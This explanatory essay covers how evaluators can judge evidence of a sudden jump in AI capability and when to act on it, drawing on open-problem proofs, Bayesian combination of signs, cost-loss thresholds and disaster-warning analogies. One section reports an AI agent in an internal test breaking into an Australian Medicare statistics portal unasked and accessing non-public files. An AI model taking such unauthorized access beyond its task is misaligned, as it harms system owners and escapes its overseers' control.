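Solving a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades is much harder to fake than a high benchmark score. The answer can't have leaked into the training data if nobody knew it, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the harness or scoring rule. The evaluator has to establish that the problem was really open and that the proof is correct.

One embarrassing claim failed the first condition in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. This was a useful literature search, not a mathematical breakthrough. It also matters how hard experts had already tried, since some problems remain open because hardly anyone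 has worked on them.

A stronger case came in September 2026, when OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar award. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, says the model took 88 hours.

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. That makes a gap in the reasoning very unlikely, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians intended, because a slightly wrong definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. If there is no formal proof, specialists have to read the argument. The Millennium Prize rules require at least two years to pass after a solution is published and the solution to win general acceptance, so even a correct Navier–Stokes proof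 could not earn the award before late 2028.

A company that announces solved problems should also disclose how many the model attempted, and at what cost, so that outsiders can calculate its success rate. A few checked solutions to famous problems would be better evidence of a jump than hundreds of unchecked ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to older results. It gives more weight to the gold-medal score that officials certified for a Google model at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad than to companies' self-reported records.

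Even a fully checked proof is primarily evidence of mathematical ability. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to treating solved open problems as proof of general intelligence. Patel thinks the ability will carry over to at least one other field. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, where persistence can uncover many easy gains that people have missed. His argument could hold for making programs run faster, where each attempt gets a clear score, but it is less convincing for experiments that take weeks of computing time or have results that are hard to interpret.

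### What testimony is worth

When judging a statement by an insider or a skeptic, it helps to ask whether the person would have said the same thing if nothing had changed. Marcus notes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Elon Musk was already talking about the singularity in 2017, so listeners learn almost nothing when he says it again. Marcus's own rejection of such claims is equally predictable, since he has criticised this kind of AI for years. His arguments can still be good, such as his complaint that executives who announce the singularity never define it.

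Testimony is more informative when it is surprising or when the speaker gives something up by offering it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he left before his shares in the company had vested, so he was very likely sincere. But he was warning about danger, not measuring how fast models improve.

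Executives' statements are harder to interpret. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, both called for slower development that month. This seems to go against their interests, but warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, Hyperdimensional reports. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the filing deserves more weight than a podcast remark. But those penalties also give companies a reason to list every conceivable risk, and "may" doesn't commit Anthropic to much.

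Two of the critics of METR's report work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's main rivals, although they were speaking for themselves. METR has less at stake, and Zvi points out that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Because METR's finding contradicts its team's expectations, it is probably the most valuable evidence here, even though much of what supports it is redacted.

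Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark results. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that progress in 2026 would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, but METR later estimated a factor of 1.9 at Anthropic. Early in the year, the AI Futures Project moved its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's expected date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI capable enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

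Forecasts may instead overestimate AI's performance on practical work. The AI 2027 scenario implied that by July 2026 the best models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 11 hours. The equivalent figure in OpenAI's internal data was 15 minutes, 44 times shorter. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but the gap is too large to ignore. A forecaster's accuracy on test scores therefore does not justify equal trust in their predictions about what AI will do in a laboratory or an office.

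Zvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that several prominent forecasters revised their predictions after METR's November report. An evaluator should not count each revision as a separate confirmation, because the forecasters were all responding to the same report.

### Combining the signs

The rule for combining evidence uses odds, the probability that a jump happened divided by the probability that it didn't:

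new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if there was a jump / chance of the sign if there wasn't)

If a test catches 90% of real jumps and has a false positive rate of 38%, each flag multiplies the odds of a real jump by 0.90/0.38, or about 2.4. With an assumed prior of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and one flag brings the probability to the 21% calculated earlier. A second, independent flag raises it to about 38%, so a real jump is still less likely than a false alarm.

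If the signs share a cause, the second one adds less evidence. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the chance that the second sign is a false alarm when the first one is (own calculation).

| Chance that the second flag is also false | Probability of a jump after both flags |
|---|---|
| 38% (independent) | 38% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 90% | 21% |

In the last row, the second flag adds no information. Anthropic's automation index, its staff polls and METR's estimate all rely on the same company's records, employees and models, so they probably belong in the lower half of the table. Anthropic's index and the number of software downloads have much less in common, so a sharp rise in both would be better evidence than a sharp rise in two measures from Anthropic.

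The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. If the first test flags a jump and an independent second test does not, the probability that the jump is real falls to about 4%. This holds only if the second sign has had time to appear, so flat sales are not a reason to dismiss a month-old jump.

One sign that rarely appears by accident can be stronger evidence than several common ones. Suppose that a certain kind of mathematical result follows half of all real jumps in mathematical ability but appears in only 5% of cases without one. Seeing that result would raise a 10% prior probability of a jump to 53%, compared with 38% after two ordinary flags.

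The final table lists the main signs, including the number of software flaws a model finds. The times are rough judgements.

| Sign | What else could explain it | How soon it appears |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads more of a company's research | Extra minor tasks, a generous rater, or work that was already close to the line | Weeks, but only insiders see it |
| Staff feel more productive | Enthusiasm, or a poor sense of the time saved | Days |
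| Programmers write more code | Cheaper tools, longer programs, more discarded work | Weeks |
| Companies release more software that people use | More staff, better marketing | Months to a year |
| Revenue or compute prices rise faster | Customers changing supplier, a chip shortage | Months |
| A model finds many more software flaws | A larger search, or many trivial flaws | Weeks, and longer to confirm |
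| A model solves a famous open problem | An overlooked earlier solution, an error, a badly worded formal statement | Days with a Lean proof, otherwise months or years |
| An insider gives a warning | Financial interest, or an honest mistake | Days to months |
| Forecasters revise their dates | They all read the same report | Weeks after the evidence is public |

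## The cost of a false alarm against the cost of a late response

Once an evaluator has estimated the probability that a jump is real, someone has to decide whether that probability is high enough to act on. Meteorologists have long used a simple rule that weighs the costs of the two possible mistakes. It can be used, for example, to decide when a frost forecast justifies the expense of protecting an orchard.

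Let p be the probability that the jump is real. F is the cost of acting needlessly, and L is the loss that acting in time would avert, minus the cost of the action. Someone who acts wastes F with probability 1 − p, and someone who does nothing suffers L with probability p. Acting is therefore the better bet when (1 − p)F is less than pL, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + L)

If a false alarm and a late response to a real jump would cause equal losses (F and L), the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the jump is real. If L is 20 times F, the threshold is just under 5%, so it can be right to act on a jump that probably didn't happen. L is an average, because a real jump may do no harm. If a jump has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 200 and otherwise causes none, L is 20.

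### Three responses to the same evidence

The table applies the rule to three responses, with L set to 20 and the cost of a needless restricted release set to 1. L and all the costs are assumptions. The last column uses the 21% probability calculated earlier for one flag from a noisy trend test.

| Response | F | Act above | Expected waste at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.08 |
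| Restricted release | 1 | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| Long halt to development | 10 | 33% | 7.9 |

Doing nothing has an expected cost of 4.2 (21% of 20). More testing and a restricted release would each cost less, but a long halt would not. Even the halt would be justified for someone who started with a higher prior and reached a probability of 50% after the same flag. That person and someone at 21% could therefore disagree about a halt and still agree to restrict the release.

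The table compares each response with doing nothing and assumes that each one averts the whole loss. A company that has already restricted a model should ask how much more a halt would avert. If the restriction averts 15 of the 20, a halt averts only 5 more and costs another 9 if it proves needless, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of a breakthrough is above 9/14, or 64%. Testing averts nothing unless someone acts on the result, but even if it reduced the expected loss from a real breakthrough by only 5, it would be worth doing at any probability above 2%.

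Reversible steps are easier to justify under this rule because their cost depends on how long they last. If restricting a model for a year has a cost of F = 1, lifting the restriction after a month reduces the cost to about 0.08. A long halt is harder to undo, since staff leave and rivals catch up. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't be undone because anyone may have kept a copy.

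### Disagreements about the costs

People disagree about L at least as much as they disagree about p. When p is 21%, a restricted release is worthwhile if L is above 3.8, and a long halt if L is above 38 (own calculation). Someone who puts L at 2 should reject both, and someone who puts it at 200 should accept both, even if they agree completely about the benchmarks.

Those who fear premature restriction think F is larger than it looks. Programmers can't use a withheld model to fix software flaws, and medical researchers can't use it to look for drugs. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody knows what the users would have achieved. Restrictions can also outlast the reason for them, and they leave powerful tools in the hands of a few companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for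 superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. They would rather make society more resilient. They also think L is fairly small, because slow adoption leaves time to react.

Those who fear a late response reply that some losses are permanent, while a company can always release a model later. They can also cite David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to change by the time its effects are obvious. If this holds for AI, waiting for proof would mean acting when it is least effective.

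Both arguments are sound within limits, and which one matters more depends on the response. The case against premature restriction is much stronger for a long halt than for a month's delay. The case against waiting is strongest when the next step is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights.

The decision-maker may also face different costs from everyone else. A laboratory bears most of F through lost sales, but people outside it may bear most of L. If the laboratory counted only a tenth of L, its threshold for a restricted release would rise from 4.8% to 33%. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found across ten studies with 5,342 participants that individuals hesitate to warn about unlikely but large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens.

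### A test on volcanoes

There have been too few AI jumps to show how well the rule works, but volcanoes have long records. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) calculates what would have happened if authorities had acted on alerts from a machine-learning model that forecasts eruptions from seismic data. At Whakaari in New Zealand, if each false alarm costs $0.5 million and a missed eruption has a 20% chance of causing a $20 million loss, acting on the alerts would have cut total costs by 36%. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, it would have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms for a single eruption.

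These calculations were made in hindsight and assume that people would have obeyed the alerts. They also show that a sensible policy can feel unpleasant. At Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, the running cost of precautions exceeded the cost of doing nothing towards the end of the record, because no disaster had happened for years. An official reviewing the policy then might well have scrapped it.

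At Ontake, the study's alerts went out when the model's output exceeded 0.8, but only about one alert in 41 preceded an eruption, so an output of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance. The rule needs real probabilities, and the 21% used here is only as reliable as the prior and error rates assumed in calculating it.

### What waiting buys

Waiting is useful if new evidence could change the decision. Suppose a company restricts a model when the probability is 21%, then runs a second, independent test like the one described earlier. If the test raises no flag, the probability falls to about 4%, just below the 4.8% threshold, and the company could lift the restriction. If it raises a flag, the probability rises to 38%, which is still below the 64% threshold for a halt, so the company should keep the restriction but go no further. The chance that the second test raises no flag is about even, so running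 it could well let the company avoid most of a year's restriction.

If a second test only reuses the first one's data, the company gains nothing by waiting. Before asking for more time, an evaluator should therefore be able to name a result that would change the decision.

Models keep improving during a delay, and the table shows how much the best time horizon grows in that time (own calculation). Seven months is METR's older estimate of the doubling time, four months is a typical recent one, and two months is an assumed case in which the pace suddenly doubles.

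| Doubling time | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | ×1.1 | ×1.3 | ×1.8 |
| 4 months | ×1.2 | ×1.7 | ×2.8 |
| 2 months (assumed) | ×1.4 | ×2.8 | ×8 |

At a four-month doubling time, the frontier horizon grows from 10 hours to about 17 during a three-month wait. This growth comes from the successors and rivals of the model under review, so a slow decision may already be out of date when it is made. If the alarm was right and progress has sped up, the horizon grows more in the same three months, as in the last row.

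Delay can also reduce what action achieves. Suppose L falls from 20 to 10 after three months because part of the harm has already happened. The threshold for a restricted release then rises from 4.8% to 9.1%, so someone who waits may need stronger evidence than they would have needed at the start.

Rivals have a similar effect on L. If another company has a 50% chance of releasing an equally capable model soon anyway, one company's restraint averts only half the loss, and the threshold for a long halt rises from 33% to 50%. F probably rises as well, since customers may switch to the rival. Rivals are therefore a good argument against a halt by one company, but a much weaker one against testing, for which F is small, or against a short restriction that gives people time to repair the flaws a model could exploit. An agreement among the leading companies would restore much of L, but only if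 each could check that the others were keeping it.

### How delays add up: the Medicare intrusion

An incident in Australia shows how the time in a response is spent. In June 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent research medical spending in an internal test. When the agent couldn't get the data it was looking for from one government website, it broke into another, a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It accessed non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates below are in Australian time, so the intrusion is dated 19 June, although it was still 18 June in the United States.

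| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: from the intrusion until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Notification: until OpenAI emailed the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Escalation: until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Publication: until the prime minister announced it | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The first three stages add up to 92 days. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in that time. Detection took more than half of the delay. OpenAI found the intrusion only when it retrospectively reviewed billions of agent runs. Australian agencies had not noticed it, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

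ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the 29 days before its email "validating and investigating the facts". Careful checking is reasonable before a public accusation or a costly shutdown. But a private note saying that something may have happened does almost no harm if it turns out to be wrong, so the rule favors sending one even when the probability is very low. OpenAI could have kept investigating after sending it.

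The email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours before anyone read it. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. It rated the incident as low impact, which was fair to the damage but poorly reflected what the incident implied about AI. An agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to, and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only on the ninth day. When a minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved the institute, the agency's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the incident. People who handle such incidents are looking for damage, so they can easily treat a sign of new capability as a minor technical fault.

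The government has since promised to require such reports. Its review recommended that it consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the rules will form part of a bill planned for 2027, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a duty to report. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, which would lower their own F in the rule.

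The government hasn't set the deadline, but assuming it were three days after discovery, it would have saved 26 of the 92 days. Telling the prime minister's office the day after the email would have saved another eight. Only better monitoring of its agents could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. According to Head Topics, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke claimed that the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is roughly right, a more harmful intrusion could have ended before anyone opened the email.

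### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

So far, F has included only the direct cost of a needless response. A false alarm may also make people less willing to act on the next one, unless the only response was private testing. Suppose a false alarm lowers the chance that people heed the next real one from 90% to 85%, and L is again 20. The expected cost of that lost trust is 5% of 20, or 1, which doubles F for a restricted release and raises its threshold to 9.1%.

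Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on the size of this effect. About 75% of them in the United States are false alarms, close to the 79% for a flag that is right 21% of the time. Researchers call this share the false alarm ratio. It differs from the false positive rate, which is how often a test raises an alarm when there is nothing to find.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. Simmons and Sutter attribute this to people taking shelter more slowly after experiencing many false alarms. But they didn't measure how people responded to warnings, so something else about those areas could be responsible.

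Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower for each additional ten percentage points in the county's false alarm ratio (own calculation from the published coefficient). Yet the ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Nearly two thirds rated them as rare, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. It is hard to see how people could lose trust because of false alarms they hadn't noticed. They may react to experience without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way that affects behavior. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

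*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to do so. But the average ratio in the sample was about 87%, and for around 30% of participants, every recent warning in their county had been false. A study with so few accurate warnings might miss an effect that appears when the ratio rises from 40% to 70%.

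Counties differ in many ways, so an experiment is more convincing. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, had British participants decide over ten rounds how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. They randomly gave some participants forecasts that exaggerated the risk, so that 58% of the warnings were false instead of 25% (own calculation). These participants later paid less for protection when they received a warning. But this effect was small compared with that of the forecast's stated probability, which people continued to take into account.

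The evidence therefore suggests that false alarms reduce trust modestly, at least when they are occasional and well explained. Repeated false alarms can do more damage. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that in Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation siren has gone off by mistake so often that the mayor now waits at the evacuation site and finds that "nobody's coming up". The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about what happened, which can reduce skepticism. Openness may help because many people care whether a false alarm had a good reason. About a third of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a warning without just cause.

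Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms, but it has also caused US forecasters to miss more tornadoes and give shorter notice, The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports. Simmons sees merit in the change. But in the 2009 study, false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, so accepting shorter warning times to reduce false alarms should save few lives. Making warnings more precise is a better remedy. Warnings for whole counties took up 234 million hours of Americans' time a year between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. The weather service later began to warn only the area in a storm's path. An AI company can do something similar by restricting a model's hacking abilities while leaving the rest of the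 model available.

### Influenza and nuclear warnings

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009. The virus had spread around the world, but it was milder than many had feared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Later estimates were roughly ten to thirty times higher, which was still comparable to ordinary seasonal influenza. Governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. France had ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than 10% of its people. Critics in the Council of Europe accused the WHO of wasting public money. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticized the lack of a good measure of severity.

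The WHO's top alert level depended on how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed. Some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, so a declaration that was accurate about spread triggered spending suited to a severe disease. An AI evaluator could cause the same confusion by announcing a "breakthrough" without saying whether the model is dangerous.

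Five years later, the WHO made the opposite mistake. It had known about an Ebola outbreak since March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August. Some observers thought that the criticism over influenza had made it too cautious. That is hard to prove, since officials also worried about harming the economies of the affected countries. But the case suggests that false alarms may discourage the people who issue warnings more than the people who receive them, which fits the reluctance that Caviola and colleagues found.

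Nuclear early-warning systems have produced false alarms that officers had much less time to check. In November 1979, screens at the US air defense command showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had run a training scenario on a live computer. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no sign of an attack. By then, fighter planes and the president's airborne command post had taken off. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles.

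The decision rule explains why these officers were right to demand so much proof before a launch. A needless launch would have been catastrophic, while a justified one would not have stopped the missiles already on their way. F was therefore much larger than L, and the threshold was close to 100%. F was tiny for sending up the command post, so that step was sensible on weak evidence. Checking an alarm against an independent instrument carries over well to AI, but cheap, reversible steps such as more testing do not require such a high standard of proof.

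AI also differs from these cases in ways that make trust harder to maintain. Tornado forecasters issue many warnings a year and soon learn which were right, so they can measure their error rates. AI evaluators have few cases, and they may never find out whether a restriction prevented harm or was needless. But their warnings go mainly to companies and officials, who can read a probability and ask for the reasoning behind it. The British experiment is therefore probably a better guide for AI than the tornado surveys, and it supports publishing the probability estimate rather than just an alarm. Readers will still need patience, because ten independent warnings of a 5% chance will all come to nothing about 60% of the time, even if each was accurate. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online story, describes villagers who fail to understand this.

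### GPT-2 and the problem of judging afterwards

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote far more coherent text than its predecessors. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the largest to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. Critics accused it of seeking publicity and of preventing other researchers from checking its claims. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

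The delay produced information about the risk of release. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model, which was already public, scored 6.72, so releasing the full model would add little risk. But the delay could not have prevented misuse for long. In August, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

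The absence of harm doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to wait. At a threshold of 4.8%, a company that acts correctly on borderline cases will restrict about 20 harmless models for each dangerous one. The restriction also did little damage, delaying researchers' full access by nine months. Better criticisms are that L was small, because the model was weak and easy to copy, and that the dramatic announcement lost trust that a quieter delay would have preserved. Skeptics still bring up GPT-2 when a company withholds a model.

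Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director at the time, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* in 2024 that all of the misuses OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models released years later. He added that they had so far mattered less than he had expected.

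## Decision thresholds set in advance

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it had published no rule for deciding which models were too dangerous to release, so critics could suspect it had picked a standard to justify that decision. A company can avoid that suspicion by writing down its capability thresholds before the model exists. The alternative is to wait for evidence clear enough for everyone to accept.

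### The fire-alarm debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no such sign will come. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody responded. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while checking on the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm removes the embarrassment of leaving because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

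Yudkowsky claimed that signs of approaching AGI will always be open to argument. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine can play chess without general intelligence. Similar lessons should be common, because the first impressive tasks that computers master will be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used more general methods, but a skeptic could still say that Go had turned out to be easier than it looked. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, quoted his conclusion that people who wait for certainty will at best act too late to help much.

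Discounting a single result in this way is often reasonable, but discounting every result separately can hide a strong pattern. Suppose that each of ten results is 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. One of them raises a prior probability of 10% to only 14%, which is easy to dismiss. All ten together raise it to more than 85% if they are independent (own calculation), but to less if they share causes. Someone who explains away each result and returns to 10% before the next one will never change their mind.

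People can guard against this by stating beforehand what would surprise them. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI systems were then getting 50% to 60% right, and the panelist was confident that they wouldn't reach 80% or 90%. Within months, a paper reported up to 70%. The prediction still held, and because it included a number, anyone could see how close it was to failing.

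Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks groups usually respond to danger through conversation that gradually builds concern, helped by a few people willing to risk embarrassment. Yudkowsky expected the uncertainty to last almost until AGI arrives, whereas Grace expects the evidence and the discussion to keep developing. But she suspects this process will lead to action on AI too late, and the slow initial response to COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent.

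Grace's more useful point is that people build fire alarms and write the rule that everyone must leave when they ring. A dean can write that rule for a dormitory calmly in an office, without ever having to be the first to stand up. For AI, Grace recommends choosing measurable benchmarks early, getting authorities to agree on the precautions that should follow, and publishing how far away the benchmarks are. Yudkowsky predicted that any two people who proposed such an alarm would disagree about what it should be. That is a serious obstacle to a worldwide alarm for AGI, but a threshold at one company is much easier to set because only that company and its overseers have to accept it.

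### How three companies define automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table compares the main conditions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) with those in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts that Anterola and colleagues quote.

| Company and date of text | Pace of progress | Compared with | Duration |
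|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double | The pace expected without much help from AI, and the fastest such pace so far | One year |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times as fast | 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | "Historical rates" | Not stated |

All three require AI to be a cause of the acceleration, but they aren't equally strict. OpenAI's model has to cause the faster progress, while Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic's threshold also covers a pace that the company expects but hasn't yet observed. Regardless of pace, a model also meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

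Anthropic uses "double the rate of progress" to mean two years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. That is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because research also depends on things like computing power and the time experiments take. Anthropic added this clarification in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the February text could mean either.

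The July text is harder to satisfy than the April one, which Anterola and colleagues quote. In April, progress had to be double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Now it must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three model generations. For example, if the expected pace were 10 ECI points a year and the fastest earlier pace were 14, the trigger would have risen from 20 points a year to 28. The trend must also now seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could" do so.

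### Why the two numbers amount to the same thing

A doubled pace for a year sounds quite different from a fivefold pace for three months, but both produce one extra year of progress:

extra progress = (pace relative to the baseline − 1) × duration

Twelve months at double the normal pace bring 24 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. Three months at five times the normal pace bring 15 months' worth, which is also 12 more than usual. Anterola and colleagues show that this equivalence also holds if capability grows exponentially. With Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year, capability in both cases ends up nine times as high as it would have been on the normal trend.

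The equivalence assumes that "several months" means three and that both companies measure progress against the same baseline. Six months at OpenAI's pace would bring two extra years of progress. If progress in 2024 was faster than in the years before, five times the 2024 pace is a stricter test than it seems.

Even when the totals match, the thresholds treat other patterns of progress differently (own calculation, taking "several months" as three).

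| Pace and duration | Extra progress | Double for a year? | Fivefold for three months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× for 6 months | 6 months | No | No |
| 2× for 12 months | 12 months | Yes | No |
| 5× for 3 months | 12 months | Yes | Yes |
| 4× for 12 months | 36 months | Yes | No |

The last row is the most worrying because a company could gain three extra years of progress in a single year without meeting OpenAI's condition, as long as the pace stayed below five times the baseline. A threshold based on accumulated extra progress would not have this gap.

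### A rule that outsiders could check

Anterola and colleagues propose turning the companies' texts into one measurable rule. They chose the fivefold pace for three months as a common minimum because it is the most extreme of the three conditions. A company that already treats a doubled pace as serious has little reason to object to a rule that applies only at five times the pace.

Their first step is to measure progress, for which they suggest the ECI, since METR's time-horizon suite was close to saturation. The second step is to fit a line to a company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. The slope of that line, r₀, is the baseline pace. The third step is to calculate the pace of the newest record-setting model from the company:

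r = (new score − earlier score) / (time between the two models)

The company has crossed the threshold if r/r₀ is at least 5 and the two models are at least three months apart. If the company releases models more often than that, the evaluator compares the new model with the most recent predecessor that is at least three months older. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by releasing a model every two months.

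In a hypothetical example, the baseline is 10 points a year and three models score 150 on 1 January, 157 on 1 March and 167 on 1 May. The last two are only two months apart, so the evaluator compares the first and the third. A gain of 17 points in four months is 51 points a year, or 5.1 times the baseline, which is just over the threshold. If the newest model had scored one point lower, the ratio would have been 4.8. If the company had held the same model back until 1 June, the gain would have been spread over five months and the ratio would have been 4.1. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, which may require an outside audit.

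The baseline has to stay fixed for the same reason as in the CUSUM test, because refitting it would hide a steady acceleration. If the pace rises by half every year, from 10 points to 15, 22.5, 34 and 51, the last year is five times as fast as the first, but each year is only 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Forecasters can refit their trend to predict the next model, but a threshold has to measure how far progress has moved from the conditions people designed the safeguards for. The choice of baseline period also matters. Ho and colleagues measured speeds before and after April 2024, and using the later one as the baseline would nearly double the pace needed to cross the threshold.

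Anthropic's current text is also weak here. The February version referred to progress between 2018 and 2024, while the July version refers to the rate of progress the company would "expect" without much AI involvement. AI is already involved in nearly all of the company's research, so that rate is a matter of judgement.

The rule also lags, because a new model's score reflects research that people did with the help of older models. A crossing therefore suggests that progress should speed up further once staff start using the new model. By the time of a crossing, the company has already made about a year of extra progress. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because they want a minimum that every company could agree to.

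That minimum should rarely produce a false alarm. If the baseline were 14 ECI points a year, the threshold would require a gain of 17.5 points in three months, which is 14 more than expected. Epoch AI's 90% range for early September reached only 5.5 points above its central forecast. The rule is much more likely to miss a real acceleration than to raise a false alarm. When Anterola and colleagues applied it to Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was well below 5.

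The rule cannot show what caused an acceleration, since a sudden increase in computing power could raise the scores just as much. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on computing has also jumped, but they argue that faster progress deserves extra safeguards whatever its cause, because defenses against misuse would have less time to catch up. Their argument is convincing if the purpose is to protect the public, but an evaluator trying to detect a feedback loop in which AI improves itself still has to establish the cause.

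### Acting without proof

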